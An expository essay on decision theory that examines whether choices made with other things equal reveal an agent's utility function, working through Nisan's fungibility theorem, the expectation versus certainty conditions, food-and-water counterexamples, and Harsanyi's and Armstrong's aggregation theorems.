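# When choices made with other things equal reveal what an agent optimises

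## Values, lotteries and choices with other things equal

Decision theory studies how agents, such as people, firms, governments or machines, choose or ought to choose when they cannot be sure what their choices will lead to. Much of the theory starts from what an agent wants and works out what it should do. One can also start from the choices an agent makes and try to work out what it is optimising.

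A natural way to find out what an agent optimises is to offer it options that differ in only one respect. Suppose an agent chooses between possible futures for a group of people. Whenever all the options contain the same number of people, it picks the one with the highest average happiness. Does it optimise average happiness?

Choices made with other things equal do not necessarily reveal what an agent optimises. Suppose an agent must choose between 100 people with an average happiness of 6 and 100 people with an average of 5. It will pick the happier group whether it cares only about the average or only about the total, since 600 is more than 500. The choices of these two kinds of agent can differ only when the group sizes differ. Between 100 people at 6 and 200 people at 5, an agent that cares about the average picks the smaller group, while one that cares about the total picks the larger,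 since 1,000 is more than 600. An agent that always picks the happier group when populations are equal could therefore be optimising the average, the total or any mixture of the two. Whether such choices can ever show more than this depends on exactly what "other things equal" means, which requires a few definitions.

### Values, lotteries and utility

A value, or value function, assigns a number to each complete course of events. Examples are total happiness, average happiness, the agent's own happiness and the number of days the agent survives. The number applies to the whole course of events, not to a moment in it or to a good that somebody owns. An agent may have several values at once.

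Most real options do not lead to one course of events for certain. A lottery is an option that leads to different outcomes with stated probabilities, and the expected value of a lottery is the average of a value over its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An example comes from the comments on Nisan's *A fungibility theorem* (2013), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Two friends have enough money for one raffle ticket, which may win them a koala, a lemur, a macaw or nothing. One of them scores these outcomes 3, 2, 1 and 0. Three tickets are on sale:

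| Ticket | Koala | Lemur | Macaw | Nothing | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% | 0.60 |
| b | 20% | 2% | 2% | 76% | 0.66 |
| c | 0% | 30% | 4% | 66% | 0.64 |

The sum for ticket a is 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.6. This friend wants ticket b, although it is the most likely of the three to win nothing.

If all the friend's choices between lotteries fit these scores, the scores are the friend's utility function, which is the function whose expected value an agent's choices maximise. A utility function can differ a good deal from a value, though the two are easy to confuse. A value measures something in the world, such as days or happiness, while a utility function summarises how somebody chooses, including how they treat risk. *Pinpointing Utility*, another LessWrong post, describes a gamble that doubles your remaining lifespan with a probability of 60%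 and kills you otherwise. With 40 years left, the gamble offers 48 expected years (60% of 80), so anyone who maximises expected years has to take it. Most people would presumably decline. They may still have a utility function, but it is not the number of years they live.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

When does an agent have a utility function at all? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in 1944. Their theorem concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, and it needs four axioms:

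- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does so after someone mixes the same chance of C into both.

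(The wording of the last two axioms follows *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*.) An agent that satisfies all four axioms has a utility function u, and it prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has a higher expected value of u. Conversely, any agent that maximises the expected value of some function satisfies the axioms, and this direction is easier to prove.

To measure an agent's utilities, we can set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and chance 1 − p of the worst. For the friend at the raffle, the koala has utility 1, the lemur 2/3, the macaw 1/3 and winning nothing 0, so the friend is indifferent between a lemur for certain and a gamble with a 2/3 chance of a koala and a 1/3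 chance of nothing.

These scores differ from those in the table, but this doesn't matter because the theorem fixes u only up to its scale and zero point. If u fits the agent's choices, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. Multiplying the friend's scores by 10 and adding 5 gives the tickets 11, 11.6 and 11.4, and ticket b still scores highest. A utility of zero therefore has no special meaning, nor does it make sense to say that one outcome has twice the utility of another. Ratios between differences, however, stay the same. The step from macaw to koala is twice the step from macaw to lemur on every permitted scale, which is another way of describing which gambles the friend would accept. *Pinpointing Utility* quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern's description of utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

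The theorem contains nothing about happiness. An agent that wants everyone to be miserable can satisfy all four axioms, and Nisan warns in a footnote that utility functions of this kind have nothing to do with hedonistic utilitarianism, the moral view that happiness is what counts. The theorem also gives one number to each whole outcome and does not divide that number among the outcome's parts. *Pinpointing Utility* illustrates this with sandwiches and sunshine. You may know exactly how much each adds to an ordinary day and still not know what the two are worth together, because somebody may have taught you as a child that bread in the sun is a terrible thing. The utilities of the parts may add up for a particular agent, but the axioms do not guarantee it.

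The axioms are also open to doubt, including completeness. Most philosophers and decision theorists think of preferences as judgments about which option is better, and a person may well have no such judgment about two very different lives. A choice between those lives may then not reveal a preference. Completeness looks harmless to anyone who studies behaviour alone because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out, if a preference is only a disposition to choose, an agent that has to choose will always reveal one.

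Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, objected to Nisan that fairness may not be a value in the sense defined above, because it can attach to the lottery itself and not to any of its outcomes. Another commenter gave the example of a last piece of candy that could go to Alice or Bob. A fair-minded person may prefer tossing a coin to giving it directly to either child. If the only outcomes are "Alice has it" and "Bob has it", no utility function fits this preference, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, which can't be greater than both. A utility function can fit if the coin toss counts as part of the outcome. The participants settled on ruling this out by assuming that the agent and its coin stand outside the world that the values describe, so that the agent has no preferences about how it decides. The theory then can't describe some fair-minded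 people. But without some such restriction, almost any pattern of choices maximises something, and we would learn very little from watching an agent.

### Maximising without calculating

The claim that an agent's choices maximise u describes what the agent picks, and doesn't imply that the agent computes u. An agent might work from habit, a list of rules or a printed table of answers, and still choose exactly as if it had worked out the expected value of u every time. Nisan and Wei Dai argued at some length under the post before they found that part of their disagreement came from confusing the claim about maximising u with the claim about computing it.

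A commenter in the same discussion gave a real example from early research on statistical prediction. Researchers took an expert's past judgments, such as a doctor's diagnoses, and fitted a linear regression to them, which means they found the weighted sum of observable facts that best reproduced those judgments. The regression did better than the expert on new cases. The commenter's explanation was that it had captured much of the expertise and less of the fatigue and the off days. A weighted sum can describe a person's judgments quite well even if the person never calculates it, as the doctor presumably never did.

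So when we ask whether an agent "optimises" average happiness, we should use the word in the weaker sense, that its choices maximise expected average happiness, because choices alone could hardly establish more.

### The post of January 2013 and the question it left

Nisan published *A fungibility theorem* on 12 January 2013. Nisan credits the main result to an earlier one by Stuart Armstrong, and says the post grew out of discussions with Andrew Critch and Julia Galef. Nisan begins by objecting that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem describes agents that obey its axioms, which humans don't.

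Nisan's example is a child who would rather be an astronaut than a mermaid, a dinosaur than an astronaut, and a mermaid than a dinosaur. These preferences are circular, which violates transitivity, and anyone could exploit the child by charging a small fee for each swap, forever. This is a reason to want consistent preferences, but it doesn't help the child choose which ones to have, because every utility function the child could adopt will conflict with at least one thing the child really wants. This raises the question of why anyone would adopt one.

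The post's answer starts from a list of things that a person may care about. It includes the person's own welfare and life satisfaction, the welfare of the family, everyone's total welfare, everyone's average welfare, the total welfare of all mammals and the survival of human civilisation. (The post says "welfare" where the comments mostly say "happiness".) The list trails off in an ellipsis, though the theorem does need it to end somewhere, as Nisan notes in *Proof of fungibility theorem* (2013), the appendix with the proof. Suppose that each item is a value v1, v2 and so on, and that the person wants to optimise each of them, other things equal. Nisan claims that if such a person is rational in the von Neumann-Morgenstern sense, the person's utility function is a weighted sum:

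u = c1·v1 + c2·v2 + c3·v3 + ...

The weights c1, c2 and c3 are fixed, nonnegative numbers that set the rates at which an agent trades one value for another. Someone who gives a weight of 3 to their own welfare and 1 to their family's will give up one unit of their own for anything more than three units of their family's, whether the family is thriving or desperate. The theorem named in the title gives people who are not yet rational in this sense a reason to adopt some weighted sum of their values.

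This strong claim depends on the phrase "other things equal", because the four axioms don't make utility a sum of anything, as the bread in the sun showed. Nisan defines the phrase in a footnote. Suppose the expected level of every value except v1 is the same whichever action you take. Then you choose an action that maximises the expected level of v1. The same must hold for each of the other values when it is the only one at stake.

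The test requires more than preferring more of each value to less. Someone who turns down the lifespan gamble when nothing else is at stake fails it for years of life, however much they want to live longer. Because the footnote refers to expected levels, the test covers both options that fix the other values for certain and options where those values are equal only on average.

One commenter challenged this last point with an agent that values food and water and survives for a number of days equal to their product. The reply was that this agent will indeed choose the option with the most expected food when every option comes with a guaranteed 3 units of water, but not when the options only have the same expected water, so the footnote's condition fails and the theorem doesn't apply. The commenter accepted the correction and said the question was now whether the things that people intuitively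 think of as separate values, "my happiness, total happiness, average happiness", satisfy the condition.

This matters because total and average welfare are both on Nisan's list. The post also suggests that anyone who cares only about these two will find it hard to escape the Repugnant Conclusion, the philosopher Derek Parfit's name for the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members are all very happy. If total and average welfare fail the condition, the theorem does not support that suggestion. This part of the discussion ends with one more sentence, given without an argument: "Admittedly, I'm pretty sure they don't."

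## Holding a value fixed for certain or only on average

The exchange about food and water depended on whether every option has the same level of a value for certain or only on average.

Nisan's footnote covers both holding a value fixed for certain and the weaker demand of holding it fixed only on average, so separate names for the two are useful. Suppose an agent has values v1, v2, v3 and so on.

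- Certainty condition: whenever every option gives each value except v1 the same level for certain, the agent picks an option with the highest expected level of v1.
- Expectation condition: whenever every option has the same expected level of each value except v1, the agent picks an option with the highest expected level of v1.

The same must hold for v2, v3 and the rest in place of v1. Both conditions concern the expected level of the value at stake, so an agent that dislikes gambling with v1 fails both. They differ only in whether the options keep the other values equal for certain or only on average.

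Any agent that meets the expectation condition also meets the certainty condition. If every option comes with exactly 3 units of water, then the expected amount of water is also 3 in every option, so the expectation condition applies. The reverse doesn't follow, because the certainty condition places no limits on what an agent does when water averages 3 units but varies. To show that the two conditions differ, we need an agent that passes every test with fixed water but fails one where only the average is fixed. Commenters on *A fungibility theorem* described such an agent on their second attempt.

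### A thousand of one or a hundred of each

The first attempt was an objection to the post's reliance on Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement is a change that raises the expected level of at least one value and lowers none. An option is a Pareto optimum if no other available option is a Pareto improvement over it. By Nisan's theorem, every Pareto optimum maximises some weighted sum of the values, provided that the agent can also choose between its options at random. The post recommends adopting such a sum because you will get more of the things you value without getting less of any other. One commenter (hereafter "the critic") replied that getting more of everything can be a terrible deal.

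The critic's agent has two values, its amount of food and its amount of water, and neither counts beyond 1,000 units. It survives for this many days:

days = 0.001·food + 0.001·water + min(food, water)

Here min(food, water) is the smaller of the two amounts, so the number of days depends almost entirely on the scarcer resource. The agent can have either 1,000 units of one resource and none of the other, or 100 units of each. The first option gives it 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 day, and the second gives it 0.1 + 0.1 + 100, or about 100 days.

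No weighted sum of food and water reliably gets this right. If food has weight c1 and water has weight c2, then 1,000 units of food score 1,000·c1 and the mixed package scores 100·c1 + 100·c2. The food scores higher unless water has at least nine times the weight of food. But an agent with those weights will choose 1,000 units of water over the mixed package. So if chance decides which resource the large offer contains, an agent that maximises a weighted sum will, at least half the time, accept an offer that kills it within a day or so.

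Suppose the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between the two large offers. The expected amounts are 500 units of food and 500 of water, compared with 100 of each in the mixed package, so the coin toss is a large Pareto improvement. But it leaves the agent with about 1 day to live whichever way the coin lands. The critic concluded that for some choices of values we shouldn't want Pareto optimality.

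The critic is surely right that the agent should refuse the coin toss, but one reply pointed out that the theorem doesn't apply to this agent. Suppose it has 3 units of water and no food, and must choose between 3 units of food for certain and a 50% chance of 7 units. The gamble offers more expected food, 3.5 units, but the agent prefers the certain 3 units, which give it 3.006 days. The gamble gives it 3.010 days if it wins and 0.003 if it loses, an average of about 1.51. Here the agent chooses less expected food even though water is fixed for certain, so it fails the certainty condition and therefore the expectation condition too.

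The reason is that most of the food in a large win is wasted. With 3 units of water, each of the first 3 units of food adds 1.001 days, and each unit after that adds only 0.001. The formula therefore makes the agent cautious about food, even though it has no aversion to risk about days.

The same agent can pass the test at other levels of water. With no water, each unit of food up to the cap of 1,000 adds 0.001 days. With 1,000 units of water, each adds 1.001 days. In both cases the agent maximises expected food, counting only food up to the cap. If we fixed water at one of these two levels, we would conclude that the agent maximises expected food whenever water is equal, and we would be wrong about every level in between. The certainty condition therefore has to hold at every level where the other values might be fixed, so one successful test doesn't establish it.

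### Food times water

The critic then switched to the agent whose days of survival equal its food times its water, so 3 units of each last it 9 days.

With water certain at 3 units, each unit of food now adds 3 days, however much food the agent already has. This reverses the agent's choice in the earlier offer. Taking 3 units of food gives 9 days, while a 50% chance of 7 units gives an expected 10.5 days, so the agent takes the gamble, as the certainty condition requires. More generally, if every option comes with w units of water for certain, the expected number of days is w times the expected amount of food, so the option with the most expected food also has the most expected days. By the same argument, the agent maximises expected water when food is fixed.

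(There is a small exception. With exactly zero water every option gives zero days, and the agent meets the condition only if it breaks the tie in favour of more food.)

Now we let the amount of water vary. The agent can have 3 units of food and 3 of water for certain, written (3, 3), or it can toss a fair coin that gives it (8, 0) or (0, 6). Expected water is 3 units either way, but expected food is 4 units with the coin toss and 3 without, so the expectation condition requires the agent to toss the coin. The agent declines because either outcome would leave it with no food or no water, and it would survive for 0 days instead of 9. It therefore fails the expectation condition.

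The example also works without zeros. A coin toss between (6, 1) and (1, 5) also has 3 units of expected water, and its expected food is 3.5 units. The agent survives for 6 days or for 5, an average of 5.5, which is still less than with the certain package. If every amount is at least 1 unit, the tie at zero water can't arise, so this agent meets the certainty condition without exception, but it still fails the expectation condition.

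The example poses a problem for inferring an agent's goals from its choices. Suppose we run every possible test with water fixed for certain, and every possible test with food fixed for certain. We would find that the agent maximises expected food in the first set and expected water in the second. The obvious guess would be that it maximises c1·food + c2·water, and that we only need to find the two weights.

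There are no such weights. Any weighted sum that gives food a positive weight favours the coin toss between (8, 0) and (0, 6) over the certain (3, 3), because the toss has more expected food and the same expected water. We can also show this without chance. Among the packages (9, 1), (1, 9) and (5, 5), the agent picks (5, 5), which lasts 25 days when each of the others lasts 9. Under a weighted sum, the score of (5, 5) is halfway between the scores of the other two, so it can't be higher than both. Food and water both change between these packages, so if we only offer choices where one of them is fixed for certain, we will never offer this one, and nothing we see will count against the weighted sum.

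### Three lotteries with the same averages

The expected amounts of food and water don't show which amounts occur together. The table shows three lotteries that each have 3 units of expected food and 3 units of expected water. The third column gives the expected survival time of the agent that survives for a number of days equal to food times water. The last column gives the expected takings of a merchant who sells food at 2 coins a unit and water at 1 coin a unit, and who wants to maximise those expected takings.

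| Lottery | Expected food and water | Survivor's expected days | Merchant's expected takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of (6, 6) or (0, 0) | 3 and 3 | 18 | 9 |
| (3, 3) for certain | 3 and 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Even chance of (6, 0) or (0, 6) | 3 and 3 | 0 | 9 |

The merchant doesn't care whether food and water arrive together, because each unit sells for the same price regardless of what else is in stock, but the survivor cares about little else. In the top lottery, plenty of food always comes with plenty of water, and no food with no water. In the bottom one, the agent always has one resource and lacks the other. The whole difference between 18, 9 and 0 days comes from the covariance of the two amounts, meaning their tendency to rise and fall together.

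An agent that meets the expectation condition must behave like the merchant. Suppose we add a little food to the bottom lottery, making it an even chance of (6.02, 0) or (0, 6). Expected water is still 3 units, and expected food is now 3.01. The expectation condition requires the agent to pick this lottery over both of the others. This makes sense for the merchant, whose expected takings rise to 9.02 coins. The survivor would be giving up 18 expected days of life for a hundredth of a unit of food that it can't use.

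A possible compromise between the two conditions would be to hold the odds of each amount of water equal, not just the average. This rules out comparing a certain 3 units with a coin toss for 6. But the top lottery, the bottom lottery and the sweetened version of the bottom lottery would still count as equal in water, since each offers a 50% chance of 6 units and a 50% chance of none, and the survivor would still refuse the option with more expected food.

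Uncertainty about water does not by itself make the survivor fail. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent gets 6 units of water or none, independently of the food. If the agent takes 3 units of food for certain, it lives 9 days on average (half of 18). If it takes a 50% chance of 7 units of food, decided by a second coin, it has a one in four chance of getting both food and water and living 42 days, for an average of 10.5. It therefore takes the gamble, as it did when water was certain. The survivor fails only when some option links the amount of food to the amount of water, so an experimenter who always draws the two independently will not see it fail.

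This distinction also affects how persuasive the argument in *A fungibility theorem* should be. Readers who see a list of things they care about, and are told that they want to optimise each one with other things equal, will probably think of cases where the other things really are equal, and may well agree. But the theorem requires them to accept the expectation condition, which also covers cases where the other things vary widely and are equal only on average. Someone can accept the claim in its everyday sense and still have good reason to reject it in the theorem's sense.

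### Values that are independent of one another

The same example came up in a separate branch of the thread, which began when one commenter complained that the critic's agent was set up wrongly, since it obviously wanted to survive, and proposed counting only days survived. The critic replied that the point was more general. For example, you might want both yourself and everyone else to be happy, and think that either is worth much less without the other.

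Another commenter defended the Pareto criterion, suggesting that if you are risk averse about some value, you can replace it with a measure of the same thing that you aren't risk averse about. For instance, someone whose utility rises with the logarithm of food should list the logarithm instead of the amount of food. The critic answered that the difficulty comes from how food and water combine, not from risk aversion, since in the original example the days survived with no water rise in a straight line with food.

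That answer is not quite right, because the original agent does become cautious about food once it has 3 units of water. But the proposed repair still fails, because no single new measure of food works for every amount of water. Extra food becomes nearly useless after the third unit when the agent has 3 units of water, and after the fiftieth when it has 50. A measure that removed this caution at 3 units of water would therefore distort the agent's choices at 50.

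The defender then conceded that a Pareto improvement in the expected levels isn't necessarily an improvement overall if the importance of one value depends on how well you are doing on another. This can happen even when your utility rises linearly with each value while the others stay fixed, as in the defender's example of v1 × v2, the same formula as food times water. The defender therefore concluded that Pareto optimality in expected levels was "not an obviously desirable criterion".

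In an edit to the same comment, the defender partly retracted this, arguing that the criterion does make sense if the values are independent of one another, which food and water are not, because both serve survival. The defender added that the theorem has to assume that, when the expected levels of the other values are fixed, utility increases linearly with each value and does not depend on how the other values are distributed around those levels.

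"Independent" has to mean here that the worth of more food doesn't depend on how much water there is. Deciding the two amounts by separate coins isn't enough, because a survivor who draws food and water separately still needs both to live. The merchant's goods are independent in the required sense, even when they arrive in the same shipment. The survivor fails the requirement about distributions, since it ranks the three lotteries in the table differently although their expected levels are identical. So the defender's assumption is much the same as the expectation condition, but it also suggests where to look for failures, namely among values that are each worth little without the other or that serve the same end.

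Are your own happiness and other people's happiness independent in this sense? The commenter who had complained about the set-up thought that a suitable choice of values could deal with the critic's case. Let x be your happiness and y everyone else's, and suppose that each is worthless without the other. The commenter proposed two new values:

v1 = min(x, 10y) and v2 = min(y, 10x)

Your happiness now counts only up to ten times that of everyone else, and theirs only up to ten times yours. Suppose the options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (2, 2), with your happiness first. The two lopsided options score zero on both new values, while (2, 2) scores 2 on each, for a total of 4. So (2, 2) is the only Pareto optimum, and it is the option you would want.

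The critic responded by adding a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10). The toss offers an expected happiness of 5 for you and 5 for everyone else, so in plain happiness it is a Pareto improvement over (2, 2). But it is worse on both of the new values, because both are zero however the coin lands. The new values give the right answer, but v1 is now your happiness with a limit that depends on how everyone else is doing, so the value itself contains the interaction that caused the trouble. The critic agreed that everything should reduce to a single utility function, and denied only that it had to be a weighted sum of things like "my happiness" and "everyone else's happiness".

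## What follows if an agent meets the expectation condition

If an agent meets the expectation condition, its utility function must be a weighted sum of its values. The critic was right that utility functions in general need not take this form. The proof takes only a few lines, and each of its assumptions can fail.

### Deriving the weighted sum

Suppose an animal shelter has two values, the number of dogs it rehomes and the number of cats. We write (4, 3) for 4 dogs and 3 cats. The shelter satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so it has a utility function u. It also meets the expectation condition. We can set u to 0 at (0, 0). Suppose we have learned from the shelter's choices that u is 20 at (10, 0) and 30 at (0, 10).

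What is the utility of (4, 3)? A lottery with a 40% chance of (10, 0), a 30% chance of (0, 10) and a 30% chance of (0, 0) also has 4 expected dogs and 3 expected cats. If the shelter is indifferent between this lottery and a certain (4, 3), then

u(4, 3) = 0.4 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.3 × 0 = 17

This equals 2 × 4 + 3 × 3. The same method gives 2·dogs + 3·cats for any package of up to 10 animals. For a larger package such as (8, 8), we can use a coin toss between (8, 8) and (0, 0). The toss has an expected 4 dogs and 4 cats, which are worth 20, so (8, 8) must be worth 40, or 2 × 8 + 3 × 8.

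All of this depends on the shelter being indifferent between lotteries with the same expected levels. The condition only requires it to pick an option with the most expected dogs when expected cats are equal, and here the two options tie. But suppose the shelter strictly preferred the certain (4, 3) to the lottery. If we added a tiny chance of one extra dog to the lottery, the condition would require the shelter to choose the lottery. By the continuity axiom, though, the shelter would still prefer (4, 3) if the added chance were small enough, so it can't have had that strict preference. The same reasoning rules out a strict preference for the lottery, so the shelter must be indifferent.

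The general proof has three steps:

1. Lotteries that agree in the expected level of every value have the same expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery therefore depends only on its expected levels x1, ..., xn, and we can write it as F(x1, ..., xn).
2. Suppose we mix two lotteries, with expected levels x and y, in the proportions p and 1 − p. The mixture has expected levels p·x + (1 − p)·y, and its expected utility is the same average of the two expected utilities. So F(p·x + (1 − p)·y) = p·F(x) + (1 − p)·F(y).
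3. A function with this property has no curvature in any direction, so it is a constant plus a weighted sum. Applied to outcomes that are certain, this gives u = c0 + c1·v1 + ... + cn·vn.

The constant c0 does not affect any choice. If two lotteries differ only in the expected level of v1, their expected utilities differ by c1 times that difference. The agent picks the lottery with the higher expected v1, so c1 must be positive.

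This last step, like the argument about the extra dog, needs a value that can vary while the expected levels of the others stay the same. Suppose a shelter takes only four-legged dogs and lists "dogs rehomed" and "paws rehomed" as its values. Options with equal expected dogs always have equal expected paws, so no choice tests the condition, and even a shelter that tries to rehome as few dogs as possible meets it.

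The converse also holds. If u is a weighted sum with positive weights, and all options have the same expected level of every value except v1, then the other terms cancel and the agent picks the option with the most expected v1. So for an agent that has a utility function, and whose values can each vary alone, meeting the expectation condition is equivalent to maximising a positively weighted sum.

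### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published a very similar result about societies in 1955, with people in place of values. If each person and society as a whole have von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions, and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is, then society's utility function is a constant plus a weighted sum of the individual ones. Harsanyi's initial proof was faulty, as Coulhon and Mongin (1989) point out, but several later authors have given sound proofs.

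Hänni's *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (2023) gives a short proof that uses only linear algebra, and the shelter illustrates its main idea. Suppose there are four equally likely outcomes: the shelter rehomes nothing, one dog, one cat, or one of each. Now suppose the probabilities of "nothing" and "one of each" rise from 25% to 35%, and the other two fall to 15%. The expected numbers of dogs and cats both stay at 0.5, but a shelter that places an extra bonus on rehoming both would prefer the new probabilities. Hänni shows that if u is not a weighted sum of the values, some shift like this one changes the expectation of u without changing the expectation of any of the values.

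Society's indifference whenever everyone is indifferent doesn't determine the signs of the weights. Hänni gives the example of a society whose utility is minus the sum of everyone's utilities, which passes the test while opposing everything that people want. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, summarises what stronger requirements achieve:

| Requirement on society | Weights |
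|---|---|
| It is indifferent between p and q whenever everyone is | Any sign |
| It also finds p at least as good as q whenever everyone does | Zero or positive |
| It also prefers p to q if, in addition, at least one person does | Positive |

The weights are unique, up to a common scale, if for each person there are two lotteries such that only that person prefers one to the other. This condition corresponds to the requirement that each value can vary while the others stay fixed.

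Harsanyi's theorem is about people's utilities, but the argument also works for other quantities. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, prove it for any finite list of functions whose attainable combinations form a convex set, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. Numbers of dogs, days survived and amounts of happiness all qualify if lotteries are available. They also show that a requirement can hold merely because it never applies, which was the problem with the paws. Suppose an agent cares only about x, while its list consists of y and −y. Raising either item on the list lowers the other, so there are no Pareto improvements and the agent trivially accepts them all, even though x is not a weighted sum of y and −y.

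Real agents will presumably not meet any of these conditions exactly. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), an approximate version of Harsanyi's indifference requirement is equivalent to the utility function being approximately a weighted sum, so the result still holds approximately when violations are small.

### Armstrong's theorem and agents without a utility function

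So far, the agent has started with a utility function. Nisan wanted to persuade people who don't have one, so the post uses a theorem by Stuart Armstrong about policies. A policy specifies what you will do for the rest of your life after every possible sequence of observations. Each policy has an expected level of each value. You can get any weighted average of two policies' expected levels by tossing a biased coin today to choose between them.

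Armstrong's theorem is that a Pareto optimum among such policies maximises c1·v1 + ... + cn·vn for some nonnegative weights. (The weights must not all be zero, or the claim would be trivial, since every policy maximises zero.)

With two values, we can prove this with a picture. We plot each policy as a point, with expected dogs increasing to the right and expected cats increasing upwards. Because the shelter can mix policies, these points fill a convex region. A point is a Pareto optimum if the quadrant above and to the right of it, edges included, contains no other point of the region. Two convex sets that only touch can always be separated by a straight line, so some line through the Pareto optimum has the region on one side and the quadrant on the other. The line can't slope upwards, because it would then cut through the quadrant. All its points therefore have the same score on some weighted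 sum with nonnegative weights, and no policy scores higher. With more than two values, a flat surface, or hyperplane, replaces the line.

Suppose the shelter can choose (10, 0), (8, 6), (0, 10) or any mixture of these. The point (8, 6) is a Pareto optimum at a corner of the region, and it maximises the weighted sum whenever a dog has between half and three times the weight of a cat. The points on the edge between (8, 6) and (10, 0) maximise the sum only when a dog has exactly three times the weight of a cat, and with those weights they all tie.

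Nisan notes that the theorem doesn't guarantee that a Pareto optimum exists. One exists if the set of attainable levels is bounded and includes its boundary, but not if the shelter could always rehome one more animal.

The theorem's converse also fails. Suppose the shelter has room for 10 dogs and can rehome up to 5 cats alongside them. If dogs have weight 1 and cats have weight 0, then (10, 0) scores as high as (10, 5), although it isn't a Pareto optimum. Strictly positive weights rule this out, but Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) show in *Characterizing Pareto Optima* that some Pareto optima don't maximise any weighted sum of that kind. They instead maximise in rounds, where each round chooses among the maximisers from the previous one and the final round uses only positive weights. The Pareto optima are exactly the points that some such sequence can select.

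Pareto optimality is therefore a fairly weak demand. A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* illustrated this with ten values and three outcomes. Outcome A scores 100 on one value and 0 on the other nine, B scores 99.99 on the first and 50 on each of the rest, and C scores 99.98 on the first and 45 on each of the rest. Most of us would prefer C to A, yet A is a Pareto optimum and C is not, because B scores higher than C on every value. For A to have the highest weighted total, the first value needs at least 5,000 times the combined weight of the other nine. Others replied that nobody has to choose those weights, and that insisting on Pareto optimality excludes many bad policies without excluding any good ones. That seems right if B is available and the agent can find it, but the commenter was worried about procedures that can't be relied on to find it.

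### From one value at a time to every Pareto improvement

Nisan asks readers whether they want more of each value, other things equal, and then recommends policies that are Pareto improvements. The recommendation doesn't follow directly from the question, because the expectation condition covers choices that affect only one value, while a Pareto improvement may raise several at once.

When two options differ in more than one value, we can often compare them by changing one value at a time. Suppose the shelter can move from (3, 3) to (5, 4). The condition requires it to prefer (5, 3) to (3, 3), because only dogs are at stake, and to prefer (5, 4) to (5, 3), because only cats are. By transitivity, it prefers (5, 4) to (3, 3).

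However, Nisan's theorem is meant for people who violate the axioms, so we can't assume that their preferences are transitive. A shelter could pick the option with the higher expected level when two options differ in only one value, and otherwise pick the option with fewer expected dogs. This shelter would meet the expectation condition but refuse to move from (3, 3) to (5, 4). Its preferences are circular, like those of the child who wanted to be a mermaid, so we would again have to rely on the argument from exploitation, which Nisan found insufficient.

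The argument also needs the intermediate option (5, 3). If the shelter can reach only (3, 3), (5, 4) and lotteries between them, every option with more expected dogs also has more expected cats, and the condition doesn't apply. We could ask about options the shelter will never face, which seems harmless for dogs and cats. This doesn't help for dogs and paws, because an option with more dogs and the same number of paws is inconceivable.

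We could instead adopt a separate principle that an agent should accept every Pareto improvement, but we would have to defend it for the particular values on the list. Although a Pareto improvement offers more of something the agent values and no less of anything else it values, an agent that needs both food and water should reject the principle for expected food and expected water.

### Weights and lists that the choices leave open

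If an agent has a utility function, meets the expectation condition, and has values that can each vary alone, we know that it maximises a weighted sum with positive weights. We know nothing else about the weights. When only dogs or only cats are at stake, the agent makes the same choices whether it gives a cat one and a half times the weight of a dog or a hundred times.

To learn the weights, we need choices where the agent gives up some of one value for another. If the shelter is indifferent between 3 dogs and 2 cats, a cat has one and a half times the weight of a dog. With n values, n − 1 suitably chosen indifferences fix all the ratios. An ordinary choice gives only a bound. The two friends with the raffle tickets are an example. The second friend scores the koala 2, the lemur 4, the macaw 0 and winning nothing 1, and so would rather have nothing than a macaw. This gives the tickets the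 following scores:

| Ticket | First friend | Second friend | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| b | 0.66 | 1.24 | 1.90 |
| c | 0.64 | 1.86 | 2.50 |

If the friends maximise a weighted sum and buy ticket c, we can conclude only that the first friend's scores have at most 31 times the weight of the second friend's. Compared with ticket c, ticket b gains 0.02 for the first friend and loses 0.62 for the second.

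A weight also depends on the units used to measure its value. The shelter could count paws instead of dogs and divide the weight by four, and no choice would change. So a large weight doesn't show that the agent cares a lot about something unless we know what one unit of it is.

Some economists fix the weights by putting every person's utility on a common scale. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, study two rules that set each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1, and add up the results. One rule takes the worst and best from the available options, and the other from all possible options. They discuss an example by the economist David Pearce involving five kindergarten children. Under option x, four of the children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of a painful illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured.

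If x and y are the only options on the scale, x gets a total of 4 and y a total of 1, because losing one toy counts as much as dying. If we also include possible outcomes in which one of the other four children dies instead, a child with 1,000 toys is very near the top of the scale. The total for y is then almost 5 while x stays at 4, so the choice of scale determines which option ranks higher.

Both rules also assume that a ranking shouldn't change if people swap preferences, so that nobody counts for more than anybody else. This is a reasonable demand on a government, but an individual agent may care more about cats than dogs. An observer who puts both on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds them up will misjudge what that agent optimises.

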